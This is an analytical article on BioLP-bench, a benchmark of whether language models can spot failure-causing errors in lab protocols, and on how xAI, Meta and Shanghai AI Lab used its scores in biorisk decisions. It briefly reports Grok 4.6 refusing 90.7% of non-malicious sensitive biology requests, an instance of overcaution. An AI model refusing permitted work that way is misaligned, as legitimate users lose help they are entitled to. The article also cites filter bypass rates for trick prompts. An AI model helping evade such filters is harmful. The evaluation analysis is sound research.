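# BioLP-bench and the evidence on how well language models understand laboratory protocols

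## What BioLP-bench asks a model to do

BioLP-bench tests how well language models understand the written procedures that biologists follow in the laboratory. A model receives the text of a routine procedure that contains some harmless oddities and one mistake serious enough to ruin the experiment, and it has to find that mistake. Igor Ivanov posted the test as a preprint on bioRxiv in August 2024. AI developers including Meta and xAI have since used it when judging whether a new model could help someone misuse biology.

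### Protocols and the cost of one wrong step

A protocol is a set of written step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, with the amounts, temperatures and waiting times for each step. Biologists carry it out in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical samples.

Many steps of a protocol can be done imprecisely, but others must be done exactly, and the person at the bench often cannot tell when something has gone wrong. The liquids are mostly colourless and the volumes tiny, so a wrong temperature or a missing ingredient may go unnoticed until the final measurement comes back blank hours or days later, and by then the mistake could be in any step.

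The scientist also can't simply look for whatever differs from the textbook. Sivakumar and Singhal (2026) point out in *BenchBench-Protocol*, a test built at the laboratory-software company Benchling, that adapting a published protocol to a new experiment is routine work, and that a correct change has to account for earlier choices and later steps. Protocols in daily use are therefore full of departures from the published text, and most of them are harmless.

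Finding the step that matters is called troubleshooting, and beginners usually depend on an experienced colleague for it. People who study biological misuse worry that a language model could take that colleague's place. They use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, places the concern at the stage where someone tries to turn a plan into a physical product, because technical execution is often the main barrier there. It cites experts who expect help with troubleshooting to give significant uplift to novices and to skilled individuals working alone. This is a hypothesis about people, and the report treats automated tests as a stand-in for studies that would measure uplift directly.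 Troubleshooting is just as useful to a student whose harmless experiment keeps failing.

### The gap in the tests of 2024

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, released its LAB-Bench suite in 2024 and observed that most science tests for AI measured knowledge. A model can score well on such a test by recalling facts about an enzyme and still fail to notice a step that would destroy it.

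Researchers had already tried to test models on tasks closer to laboratory work. *BioPlanner* (2023) tested whether a model could write a protocol from a short description. Because free-text protocols are hard to evaluate, the model had to assemble its answer from a supplied set of simplified commands, which turned writing into a series of multiple-choice questions. LAB-Bench held 2,457 questions in eight categories, including a set on protocols called ProtocolQA, and these too were multiple-choice. BioLP-bench instead gives the model a protocol with a mistake somewhere in it and asks it to find the mistake without a list of possible answers.

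The preprint has at least two versions. Its identifier contains the date 21 August 2024, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) both cite a version from 12 September 2024. Neither company records what changed, so it is unclear whether the questions differed or only the text. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *BioLP-Bench*, links to an identifier ending in 608123, while the one Meta and xAI cite ends in 608694.

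### From a published protocol to a test case

BioLP-bench is built from published protocols for common procedures. Meta counts 11 techniques, including PCR (which copies DNA), ELISA (which uses antibodies to measure a protein), DNA sequencing, and transfection (which delivers DNA into cultured cells). AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) notes that the test covers common biology lab protocols and is not tailored to work with viruses.

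Two kinds of edit then turn a protocol into a test case. Benign changes alter the text without breaking the experiment and serve as distractions. The other edit is a single mistake that makes the experiment fail. Because the mistake is deliberate, its location and correction are known from the start.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports 800 test cases "generated from multiple biological laboratory protocols", without giving the number of protocols. The cases cover 11 techniques, an average of about 73 each, so many probably share a source protocol. That would make the effective sample smaller than 800, because a model that misunderstands one ELISA protocol may fail every case built on it, and those failures are closer to one observation than to several dozen.

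Inserted mistakes may differ from the ones real scientists make. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raises this criticism of ProtocolQA, which also plants artificial errors in public protocols, and adds that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct version. Both criticisms also apply to BioLP-bench. The later *LabCompiler* (2026) combines 2,000 protocols, each with one targeted modification, with a second collection of errors that student teams in the iGEM biology competition made while writing their own protocols. Domain experts had to find and correct each of the students' errors by hand. *K-Bench* (2026) describes the same trade-off in tests built on real scientific requests, which are more realistic but lack a clean answer key.

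### An invented case: ordinary PCR

The following example, which is not from the dataset, uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to copy a harmless stretch of DNA a few hundred base pairs long. Teaching laboratories run PCR every day.

PCR repeats a short cycle of temperatures. Heat separates the two strands of the DNA. As the mixture cools, short pieces of DNA called primers attach to either end of the target stretch. An enzyme then extends the primers along each strand, turning one double-stranded molecule into two. If every cycle doubles the number of copies, 30 cycles turn one molecule into 2³⁰, or about a billion, which is enough to see as a band on a gel.

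| Step | Published protocol | Altered protocol | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heating | 95 °C for 2 minutes | 95 °C for 2 minutes | None |
| Cycle: separate the strands | 95 °C for 30 seconds | 65 °C for 30 seconds | Failure-causing mistake |
| Cycle: attach the primers | 55 °C for 30 seconds | 55 °C for 30 seconds | None |
| Cycle: extend the primers | 72 °C for 1 minute | 72 °C for 1 minute | None |
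| Number of cycles | 30 | 32 | Benign change |
| Final extension | 72 °C for 5 minutes | 72 °C for 10 minutes | Benign change |

Two extra cycles produce a little more DNA at most. A longer final extension gives the enzyme more time than it needs to finish incomplete copies, and adds five minutes to the procedure. The change to 65 °C makes the experiment fail. The first heating still separates the original strands, so the enzyme can copy them once, but 65 °C is too cool to separate the new double strands. The doubling therefore stops almost immediately, and the gel stays blank.

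A right answer would be that the heating step within each cycle is too cool to separate the strands and should run at about 95 °C. A plausible wrong answer would be that the final extension is twice as long as usual, which will generate unwanted by-products, and should go back to 5 minutes. This answer is fluent, points to a real departure from common practice, and gives a reason that sounds like biology, but a scientist who followed it would get a blank gel.

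The benign changes are meant to catch answers of this sort. If the 65 °C step were the only unusual thing in the altered protocol, a model could score by flagging whatever looked least like the PCR protocols in its training data, without understanding what the heat is for. With two benign changes, a model that detects all three edits and picks one at random will be right a third of the time; with *m* benign changes, it will be right 1/(*m* + 1) of the time. To do better, a model has to distinguish the edits by their consequences.

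The harmless edits also give some protection against memorisation. The source protocols are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A model that remembered the original perfectly could find every edit, but could not tell from recall alone which one matters. The protection is only partial, because recall still narrows the search from a whole protocol to a handful of places. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter approach that OpenAI's researchers used for one of their own tests, in which specialists with PhDs wrote out protocols that they had personally used in the wet lab and that nobody could find online.

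### From answer to score

The prompt gives the model the altered protocol and tells it to identify the mistake that would make the protocol fail. The model answers in its own words. Meta and xAI both describe the task without printing the prompt, and their descriptions differ slightly. Meta describes the core task as identifying the mistake while ignoring benign changes, whereas xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) refers to the ability to "find and correct" mistakes. The difference would matter if a model identified the right PCR step but recommended 72 °C, which is still too cool.

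BioLP-bench uses a second language model to judge whether a free-text answer matches the correct one. A program cannot simply compare strings, because two correct answers may share hardly any words, and paying biologists to read 800 replies for every new model would be slow and expensive. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the scorer compares the reply with both the original and the modified segment of the protocol. In the PCR case, it would be given both the 95 °C line and the 65 °C line, which makes grading much easier than solving the case from scratch.

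Grading these replies is easier, but it still takes judgment. A reply such as "One of the temperatures in the cycle looks too low" is true but of limited use at the bench. A reply that lists all three edits as possible problems contains the right answer but defeats the purpose of the benign changes. The grader's instructions determine whether such replies earn credit. In their descriptions of the test, Meta, xAI and the Shanghai framework's report do not give those instructions, name the grader model, or report a comparison of its verdicts with those of human biologists.

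The final score is accuracy, the share of cases that the grader marks as correct. Errors by the grader feed straight into it. Let *p* be the true share of right answers, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

measured accuracy = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If a grader is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. A model that truly solves 30% of the cases then scores 32%, which hardly matters, but one that truly solves 5% scores 9.5%, nearly double its real ability. These rates are invented, but in general a lenient grader inflates the scores of weak models most. The only way to learn the actual rates is to check the grader against human verdicts, and such checks were still immature a year after BioLP-bench appeared. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use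 Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) built an automatic grader for laboratory instructions written by models and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study before it could be called effective.

Sampling error adds a smaller uncertainty. For 800 independent cases and an accuracy near 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Meta calculates its margins by resampling the questions, which treats them as independent. If many cases do share a source protocol, the true margin is wider.

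### How ProtocolQA differs

ProtocolQA is the benchmark most similar to BioLP-bench, and developers often report the two together. It also introduces errors into published protocols, either by changing a step or by leaving one out, but its questions then describe a disappointing result and offer possible fixes. In one example, a scientist preparing DNA for sequencing sees a very low yield after a round of PCR. Of the five options, two change the primer used in the PCR step, two change how long a pellet of RNA dries, and one begins "Insufficient". The right choice is to use more primer, at a higher concentration. Meta's version of the test has 82 questions.

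A computer can mark ProtocolQA's multiple-choice answers without a grader model, which removes one source of error. But the options introduce another, since blind guessing among five earns 20% and a model can also reject fixes that make no sense until one remains. The options also narrow a long protocol down to a few candidate steps. In BioLP-bench, the model must produce the diagnosis itself, and a blind guess at one step out of 40 would succeed about once in 40 attempts. OpenAI's researchers have also used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, without the options.

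ProtocolQA is more realistic in one respect, however, because it provides a symptom to reason from, such as a blank gel or a low yield, as a scientist with a failed experiment nearly always has. A BioLP-bench case provides only the protocol and the fact that it will fail. The task is more like proofreading instructions before starting an experiment, a useful skill that overlaps with troubleshooting but isn't identical to it. A model could be good at reasoning backwards from a symptom and poor at finding the faulty line in a long protocol, or the reverse, so similar scores on the two tests need not mean similar abilities.

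## How models scored against human experts

In the summer of 2024, two of the strongest public models found only a small share of the failure-causing mistakes in BioLP-bench. The first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17%, according to figures Ivanov later gave in an online discussion. Human experts scored 38.4% on the same test, and Ivanov concluded that models were far below them.

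That conclusion held for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-preview in September. The model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 36% on BioLP-bench. Luca Righetti, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported the figure in a footnote to his blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He was questioning OpenAI's claim that o1-preview could not give a novice meaningful help with hands-on laboratory work, and wrote that 36% essentially matched the experts.

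The preprint correctly reported that GPT-4o scored far below human experts, but its general conclusion about language models was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

### Who the experts were

Ivanov used graduate students because of a lack of money, and contrasted them with the PhD-level scientists who set the baseline for ProtocolQA. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists the minimum qualification as a bachelor's degree in a relevant field plus hands-on laboratory experience.

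The BioLP-bench paper does not give the number of experts, how many cases each attempted, how long they had or whether they could search the internet. xAI also quotes the experts' 38.4% score without these details. They matter a good deal because someone with an hour and a search engine can look up an enzyme's working temperature instead of relying on memory. The experts who scored 79% on ProtocolQA could use Google.

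OpenAI described its experts more fully for TroubleshootingBench, a short-answer test based on unpublished protocols. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 12 independent experts with PhDs took part, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score as its threshold.

More senior scientists might have scored higher than Ivanov's students and widened the human lead over o1-preview. But graduate students do much of the daily bench work in university laboratories, and may have run an ELISA more recently than their supervisors. It is also unknown how hard the students tried. Righetti notes that FutureHouse thought the experts on its DNA-cloning questions could have scored higher with more effort, and searching one long protocol after another for a single wrong line is tedious.

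### What "expert level" means at 38%

An expert who scores 38% misses about six in ten mistakes. A model with the same score misses just as many, so a scientist who relied on its first answer would usually fix the wrong step.

Experts often score low on tests of this kind. The 80th-percentile expert scored only 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, and xAI gives an expert score of 22.1% for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's 2025 test of troubleshooting in virology lab work. These scores don't necessarily mean the experts were incompetent. Nobody specializes in all 11 techniques in BioLP-bench, and a biologist whose experiment fails can normally see the result, repeat a step or ask a colleague.

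Some of the missed cases may also be due to faults in the test. Righetti points out that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers. In BioLP-bench, a supposedly benign change might ruin the experiment in some laboratories, or the published protocol might have contained an error. An expert who flagged either would be marked wrong.

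The human baseline also depends on the statistic used. AI Frontiers describes the 38% as an average across experts. OpenAI's 80th percentile is a higher bar, since four in five experts score at or below it. A consensus is usually higher still. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives a consensus baseline of 80%, based on the answers most experts chose, for a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Experts who each find 38% of the mistakes could together find far more if they miss different ones, so matching the average expert is a much weaker result than matching a group.

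### Whether 36% differs from 38%

o1-preview scored 2.4 percentage points below the experts. Errors by the grader model could create or hide a gap of that size.

As an illustration, suppose that o1-preview and the students both truly find 40% of the mistakes. The model writes full, confident explanations, so the grader accepts 95% of its right answers but also 5% of its wrong ones. The students write terse notes, and the grader accepts 85% of their right answers and 2% of their wrong ones. Then

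o1-preview's score = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41.0%

students' score = 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 35.2%.

With these invented rates, equal skill produces a gap of almost six points. Neither xAI nor the Shanghai framework's report specifies whether the grader model marked the experts' answers. But the problem is general. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can differ between models, and that correcting every score with the same rates can then bias the comparison.

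If people mark a sample of the answers by hand, a researcher can estimate *s* and *f*, the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then recovers the true accuracy with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, GPT-4o's score falls from 17% to 14%, and Claude's falls from 7.1% to 2.5%. Claude's low score also limits how lenient the grader can have been. If the grader had accepted 15% of Claude's wrong answers, Claude would have scored about 15% without finding a single mistake.

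The other illustration concerns the number of protocols. If the 800 cases were independent, the 95% margin of error on a score of 36% would be 3.3 points either way. Statisticians allow for cases that share a protocol with an effective number of cases:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the number per protocol, and *r* measures how similar the results within a protocol are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 800 cases came from 80 protocols, ten from each, and *r* was 0.3. The effective number would be 800 / 3.7, or 216, and the margin would grow to 6.4 points. With a single protocol for each of the 11 techniques and the same *r*, the 800 cases would be worth about 36 independent ones, with a margin near 16 points.

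Running the test again does not fix this, because repetition reduces only the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next. Meta cautions that its own intervals combine that variation with the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. OpenAI's researchers avoided clustering in TroubleshootingBench by comparing models with experts on one question from each of its 52 protocols, but 52 questions still leave a margin of error of about 13 points at this level of accuracy.

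The experts' score also has a margin of error. Even if the experts had answered all 800 cases and every case was independent, the margin on the difference between their score and o1-preview's would be 4.7 points, about twice the observed gap. If the experts answered a total of 200 cases and the model's effective number of cases was 216, the margin would be about 9 points. The scores would then be consistent with the experts being anywhere from 12 points better than o1-preview to 7 points worse. Comparing the model and the experts case by case, on the same cases, would be more precise.

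The 36% scored by o1-preview is not detectably different from the 38% scored by the graduate students Ivanov tested. The model may be roughly level with the students, though this doesn't prove it. GPT-4o scored 21 points below them, well outside the 9-point margin, so the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview was real.

The set-up of the test may affect whether a model scores above or below the expert baseline. AI Frontiers gives OpenAI's o4-mini 34% on BioLP-bench, which is below the baseline, whereas *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives it 45.1%, which is above. AI Frontiers does not describe its settings, so the difference could come from the prompt, the grader or the amount of reasoning the testers allowed.

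### The disagreement over ProtocolQA

Ivanov raised a different concern in the comments under Righetti's post. ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench are supposed to measure similar things, but two models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could have very different scores on BioLP-bench. Ivanov called this the craziest part of the subject and wrote that "we might not measure things we think we measure."

Righetti replied that the results looked consistent when compared with the experts' scores. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81% and the experts 79%; on BioLP-bench, it scored 36% and they scored 38%. Righetti suggested that BioLP-bench might simply be "twice as hard", and would have found it stranger if o1-preview had matched the experts on one test but not the other. Righetti added that the two groups of experts might not be comparable. Ivanov agreed with this and accepted that the o1-preview scores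 were consistent, but had been referring to other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA, but 7.1% and 17% on BioLP-bench.

Noise may explain part of this puzzle. ProtocolQA is small, and with 82 questions, as in Meta's version, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the two models may not have been as close as they looked. OpenAI reported 57% for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, four points above Ivanov's figure.

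Guessing also narrows the gaps between scores. A model that knows the answer to a share *k* of five-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score *k* + 0.2 × (1 − *k*). By this formula, a score of 48% corresponds to knowing 35% of the answers, and 53% to knowing 41%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between Claude and GPT-4o only from five points to six, so blind guessing explains little of the disagreement.

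After the correction for guessing, o1-preview and the experts do about twice as well on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, but Claude does five times as well, so calling BioLP-bench "twice as hard" does not fit both models either. Odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, suit this comparison better than percentages, which bunch up near zero. The last column of the table below divides each model's odds on ProtocolQA by five, a factor chosen to fit these four pairs of scores.

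| | ProtocolQA | ProtocolQA, corrected for guessing | BioLP-bench | BioLP-bench predicted from the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 48% | 35% | 7.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| Human experts | 79% | 74% | 38.4% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 76% | 36% | 39% |

Every prediction is within about five points of the actual score, well within the noise in ProtocolQA. This evidence favors Righetti's side of the argument, and BioLP-bench could be the same kind of test as ProtocolQA, only harder. The answer format probably accounts for part of the difficulty. When OpenAI's researchers removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, the 80th-percentile expert scored only 54%. That is much lower than the 74% left after subtracting lucky guesses from the multiple-choice score, although the experts were different people. The options therefore seem to help mostly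 by narrowing the search.

Later results favour Ivanov. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports scores for 21 models on both tests, and the two sets of scores broadly agree, with a correlation of about 0.71. But four of the models scored between 63% and 65% on ProtocolQA and between 18.9% and 45.1% on BioLP-bench. Dividing the odds by five predicts about 20% for all four. Sampling error in ProtocolQA can't account for a score as high as 45.1%, because even a ProtocolQA score of 74% would predict only 29%.

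The same data show the inconsistency between benchmarks that Righetti said would be more troubling. The model o4-mini beat the expert baseline on BioLP-bench but scored 14 points below the experts on ProtocolQA. DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the experts on ProtocolQA but scored only 20.9% on BioLP-bench, little more than half their score. Ivanov wrote in 2024 that nobody knew what caused such differences. One possible cause is that ProtocolQA describes the failed result and BioLP-bench does not. Testing this would require giving the same models the same mistakes with and without that description.

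## How AI developers used the scores in judging biological risk

In 2025, AI developers began reporting BioLP-bench scores in model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. There the scores had to help developers decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. xAI compared its models with human experts, Meta compared its model with others that anyone could already download, and Shanghai AI Laboratory based a warning threshold on the expert scores.

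### xAI's comparison with experts

xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards for the test and published the results in August 2025. The model scored 47% through the interface for software developers and 44% in the consumer version. Since the expert baseline was 38.4%, xAI described both versions as "superhuman" at finding problems in protocols, and named biology as its area of highest concern.

"Superhuman" here means that Grok 4 scored higher than the graduate students Ivanov had tested, although it missed more than half of the mistakes. If the students answered all 800 cases and the cases were independent, its lead of 8.6 points would be well outside the margin of error. If they answered 200 cases and the model's 800 were equivalent to only 216 independent ones, as in the earlier illustration for o1-preview, the margin would be about 9.5 points and the lead would fall just inside it. The scores also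 varied with the set-up. Grok 4's consumer version did slightly worse than its developers' version on BioLP-bench but better on VCT, with 71% against 60%.

xAI responded to the biology results by adding filters to all its products. These block requests for substantial help with the steps that xAI considers critical to making a biological weapon. With its safeguards in place, xAI judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. It also cautioned that a high score indicates more capability, "not necessarily increased risk", since the risk depends partly on what users can get the model to do.

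A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported 39% for a cheaper model, and xAI kept the filters. Grok 4.1 followed in November with 37%, one point below the experts' score, although its ProtocolQA score rose from 76% to 79%, a change well within the noise on such a small test. The ten-point fall on BioLP-bench is harder to attribute to chance, because even with 216 effective cases the margin on the difference would be about 9 points. Grok 4.1 may have been worse at the task, or xAI may have changed the prompt or the grader. xAI does not discuss the fall and describes the two models' results as broadly similar.

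Grok 4.1 scored below the expert baseline, which Grok 4 had exceeded, but xAI did not treat that baseline as the line between safe and unsafe. It warned that the human baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own field, which also weakens its earlier claim about Grok 4, and it introduced a stronger filter. In xAI's tests, the new filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% of requests that included text designed to trick it. Those figures are better evidence of what a user could obtain from Grok 4.1 than its BioLP-bench score is.

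xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, no longer lists BioLP-bench and gives no reason for the omission. It repeats the earlier statement that the model does worse than humans on LAB-Bench's DNA-cloning questions, but the table in the same document gives the model 67% and humans 60%. xAI seems to have carried the sentence over from the Grok 4.1 card, where it was true.

The model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 also omit BioLP-bench. Both report scores on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA that asks for the single most important mistake in a protocol, which is close to the BioLP-bench task. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports 87.0%, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 79.6%, a drop within the margin of error for a test of around 100 questions. Neither card includes a human score. On OpenAI's open-ended version, the consensus expert baseline was 54% and the median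 expert scored 42%. xAI's models were therefore probably well above expert level by summer 2026, though the two companies may have used different prompts and graders.

xAI nonetheless called Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications) "sub-threshold". The card does not give the thresholds. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on VCT, for which xAI's earlier cards gave an expert score of 22%, so any threshold on that test must be far above the expert baseline. xAI also concluded that the model offered limited uplift to "an already-trained actor". That leaves out the novices whom many experts expect to benefit most from troubleshooting help. As for the 87.0%, xAI treats such results as a trigger for further review and a sign of general scientific competence, and relies on refusals and filters to prevent misuse.

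### Meta's comparison with other open models

Meta used BioLP-bench to assess Code World Model, a model for writing and reasoning about code. It planned to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could download and run it. Filters on a company's servers offer no protection when people run the model themselves. Meta therefore asked whether the release would add to what people could already do with other downloadable models.

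Code World Model scored 17.7%. Of the three models Meta chose for comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick 15.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 25.0%. Meta described its model as on par with or below similar open models, which is not quite right because its 5.2-point lead over Qwen3-Coder exceeds the combined margin of error of about 3.5 points. But Meta's argument still holds if just one available model is at least as capable, and gpt-oss-120b scored 7.3 points higher. After similar comparisons on its other biology and chemistry tests, Meta rated the risk "moderate", concluded that the release was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk, and published the weights.

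xAI's method would have given a less consistent answer. Code World Model scored less than half the expert baseline on BioLP-bench, which looks reassuring, but it matched the experts on VCT, with 23.8% against 22%. Meta's conclusion was the same for both tests, because gpt-oss-120b scored higher on each.

This relative reasoning makes sense for a single release, because someone who can already download a model that is better at troubleshooting gains little from a worse one. But it does not show that the existing level of risk is acceptable, and it could allow that level to rise gradually. With margins of error like Meta's, two models have to differ by about 4 points before the difference is reliably detectable. If five developers in turn each released a model 4 points better than the last and described it as comparable to what was already available, the best open model would go from 25% to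 45%, past the expert baseline, without any developer having reported an increase in risk. Comparing every new model with the same fixed set of older ones would prevent this.

Meta's comparison also covers only the models as released. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test models retrained to remove their safeguards or improve their ability in biology. OpenAI's researchers studied this kind of retraining for gpt-oss.

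Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open models call for more caution than closed ones, because a developer cannot recall published weights or see how people use them. They would therefore set the threshold for concern at a lower level of capability. On this view, a BioLP-bench score that is acceptable for Grok behind a filter might be too high for a model that anyone can download. They add that retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. This is less reassuring for Code World Model, which is fairly small at 32 billion parameters. Like Meta, they weigh the benefits of openness against the additional risk, and they differ from Meta mainly on how large a safety margin to leave.

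### Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning line

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested other developers' models, so it had no release decision to make. In its 2025 results, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-bench and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes these scores as a potentially concerning threshold crossing, but its formal warning level is based on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA together.

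The laboratory calls this level a "yellow line". A model that crosses it should have stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. The line is the experts' average error rate on the two tests. They got 61.6% of BioLP-bench and 21.0% of ProtocolQA wrong, so

yellow line = (61.6% + 21.0%) / 2 = 41.3%.

A model crosses the threshold when its average error rate falls below 41.3%. The table applies this rule to some of the laboratory's results and to scores from other sources.

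| | BioLP-bench | ProtocolQA | Average error rate | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 47% | 76% | 38.5% | Yes |
| o1-preview | 36% | 81% | 41.5% | No |
| Grok 4.1 | 37% | 79% | 42.0% | No |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.8% | 45.1% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% | 63.9% | 45.8% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 76.9% | 51.1% | No |

None of the models the laboratory tested crosses the threshold. Grok 4 does, according to xAI's figures, and its successor, Grok 4.1, falls just short. The differences near the threshold are smaller than the margins of error, and the testers used different settings, so the rule can't reliably distinguish o1-preview from the experts.

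Averaging also lets a weak result on one test offset a strong result on the other. o4-mini beat the experts by 6.7 points on BioLP-bench but stays below the threshold because its ProtocolQA score lowers its average. If the two tests measure partly different skills, as Ivanov suspected, that average offers little reassurance. A stricter rule would flag any model that beats the experts on either test, including o1-preview, Grok 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

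The laboratory presents the line only as a preliminary reference. It did little to elicit the models' best performance, and it suspects that some would already have crossed the line if it had done more. For biological and chemical risks overall, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It adds no BioLP-bench scores because it updates only five other areas of risk.

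### Why OpenAI used unpublished protocols

Anyone can obtain the BioLP-bench cases, including people who collect training data for language models. The benign changes give no protection once a model has seen the altered protocol with the answer.

If a model can truly solve a share *k* of the cases and has memorised the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over easy and hard cases, it will score

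*k* + *c* × (1 − *k*).

A model that had memorised 15% of the cases and could solve 30% of the rest would score 40.5%, just above the experts. The published scores show no clear sign of large-scale memorisation. Qwen3-Coder, released about a year after the test, scored only 12.5%, and Grok 4.1 scored lower than Grok 4. But nobody can rule out memorisation by a particular model without comparing its score on new cases.

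OpenAI avoided the problem with TroubleshootingBench, its test based on 52 unpublished protocols. If a protocol originally came from a publication, the scientist who wrote it down had to change several steps substantially. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in total, by introducing subtle errors such as a wrong buffer composition. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% as an indicative threshold.

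A model cannot have read these protocols online, so a high score is better evidence that it can reason about an unfamiliar procedure. The task is also closer to real laboratory work, where people adapt protocols and may have no correct version to consult. But outsiders cannot inspect the questions for errors or run the test on other companies' models. BioLP-bench, by contrast, was public, so Meta and xAI could both use it.

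### Low scores and high scores

Developers have argued that a model is safe because it scored low on these tests, and have treated high scores as a reason for caution. The argument for safety holds only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher, while to treat a high score as alarming, developers need evidence that a harmless model would probably have scored lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five could give a novice serious practical help towards causing harm. Suppose also that 90% of these dangerous models score above the expert baseline, but so do 60% of the harmless ones, because finding mistakes in a text is only part of what a novice needs. A high score then raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 27%, while a low score reduces it to 6%, so low scores are much more informative in this example.

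Low scores are much less reassuring if testers fail to draw out a model's full ability. If poor prompting meant that 30% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones scored low, a low score would reduce the probability that a model is dangerous only to 13%. Memorisation inflates scores, so it makes a high score less alarming but gives no reason to distrust a low one.

OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview and novices rested on the view that the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. In a 2024 post on OpenAI's tests, Righetti pointed out that the published results did not establish this. The model matched the experts on ProtocolQA and did well on a test of tacit knowledge, for which OpenAI gave no human score. It scored below the experts on DNA cloning, but they had tools that the model lacked. OpenAI may still have been right about hands-on skills, but tests of written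 answers could not confirm its judgment about laboratory work.

Ho and Berg's 2025 review of developers' biological tests, written for the research group Epoch AI, bears more on the second inference. They object that a user could look up the correct protocol, which implies that a model with a high score on BioLP-bench or ProtocolQA may give users little extra help. This objection is weaker for TroubleshootingBench, where there is no published version to find, and when a user has adapted a protocol and the original no longer shows which step is wrong.

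By 2026 the strongest models scored too high for developers to cite low scores as evidence of safety, but high scores did not prove that a model was dangerous. Some developers had already chosen to act without that proof. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* notes that OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and that Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution. Such measures also affect legitimate users. When xAI tested Grok 4.6 on biology requests that were not malicious but could help someone cause harm, the model refused 90.7% of those in the most sensitive group.

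## Whether understanding protocols helps people in the laboratory

Scores on BioLP-bench and similar tests matter for biological risk only if written help makes people better at physical experiments. Researchers disagree about how much it helps, mainly because they disagree about how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds people back.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists rely on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. People who study biological weapons later found this reassuring, because it implied that someone with good instructions but no training would probably fail.

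In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this comfort is false. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, then break it down into separate capabilities. Keeping cells alive, for example, involves knowing what healthy cells look like, how often to feed them and how to recognise contamination. A model can describe each of these, and know-how that has been put into words is no longer tacit.

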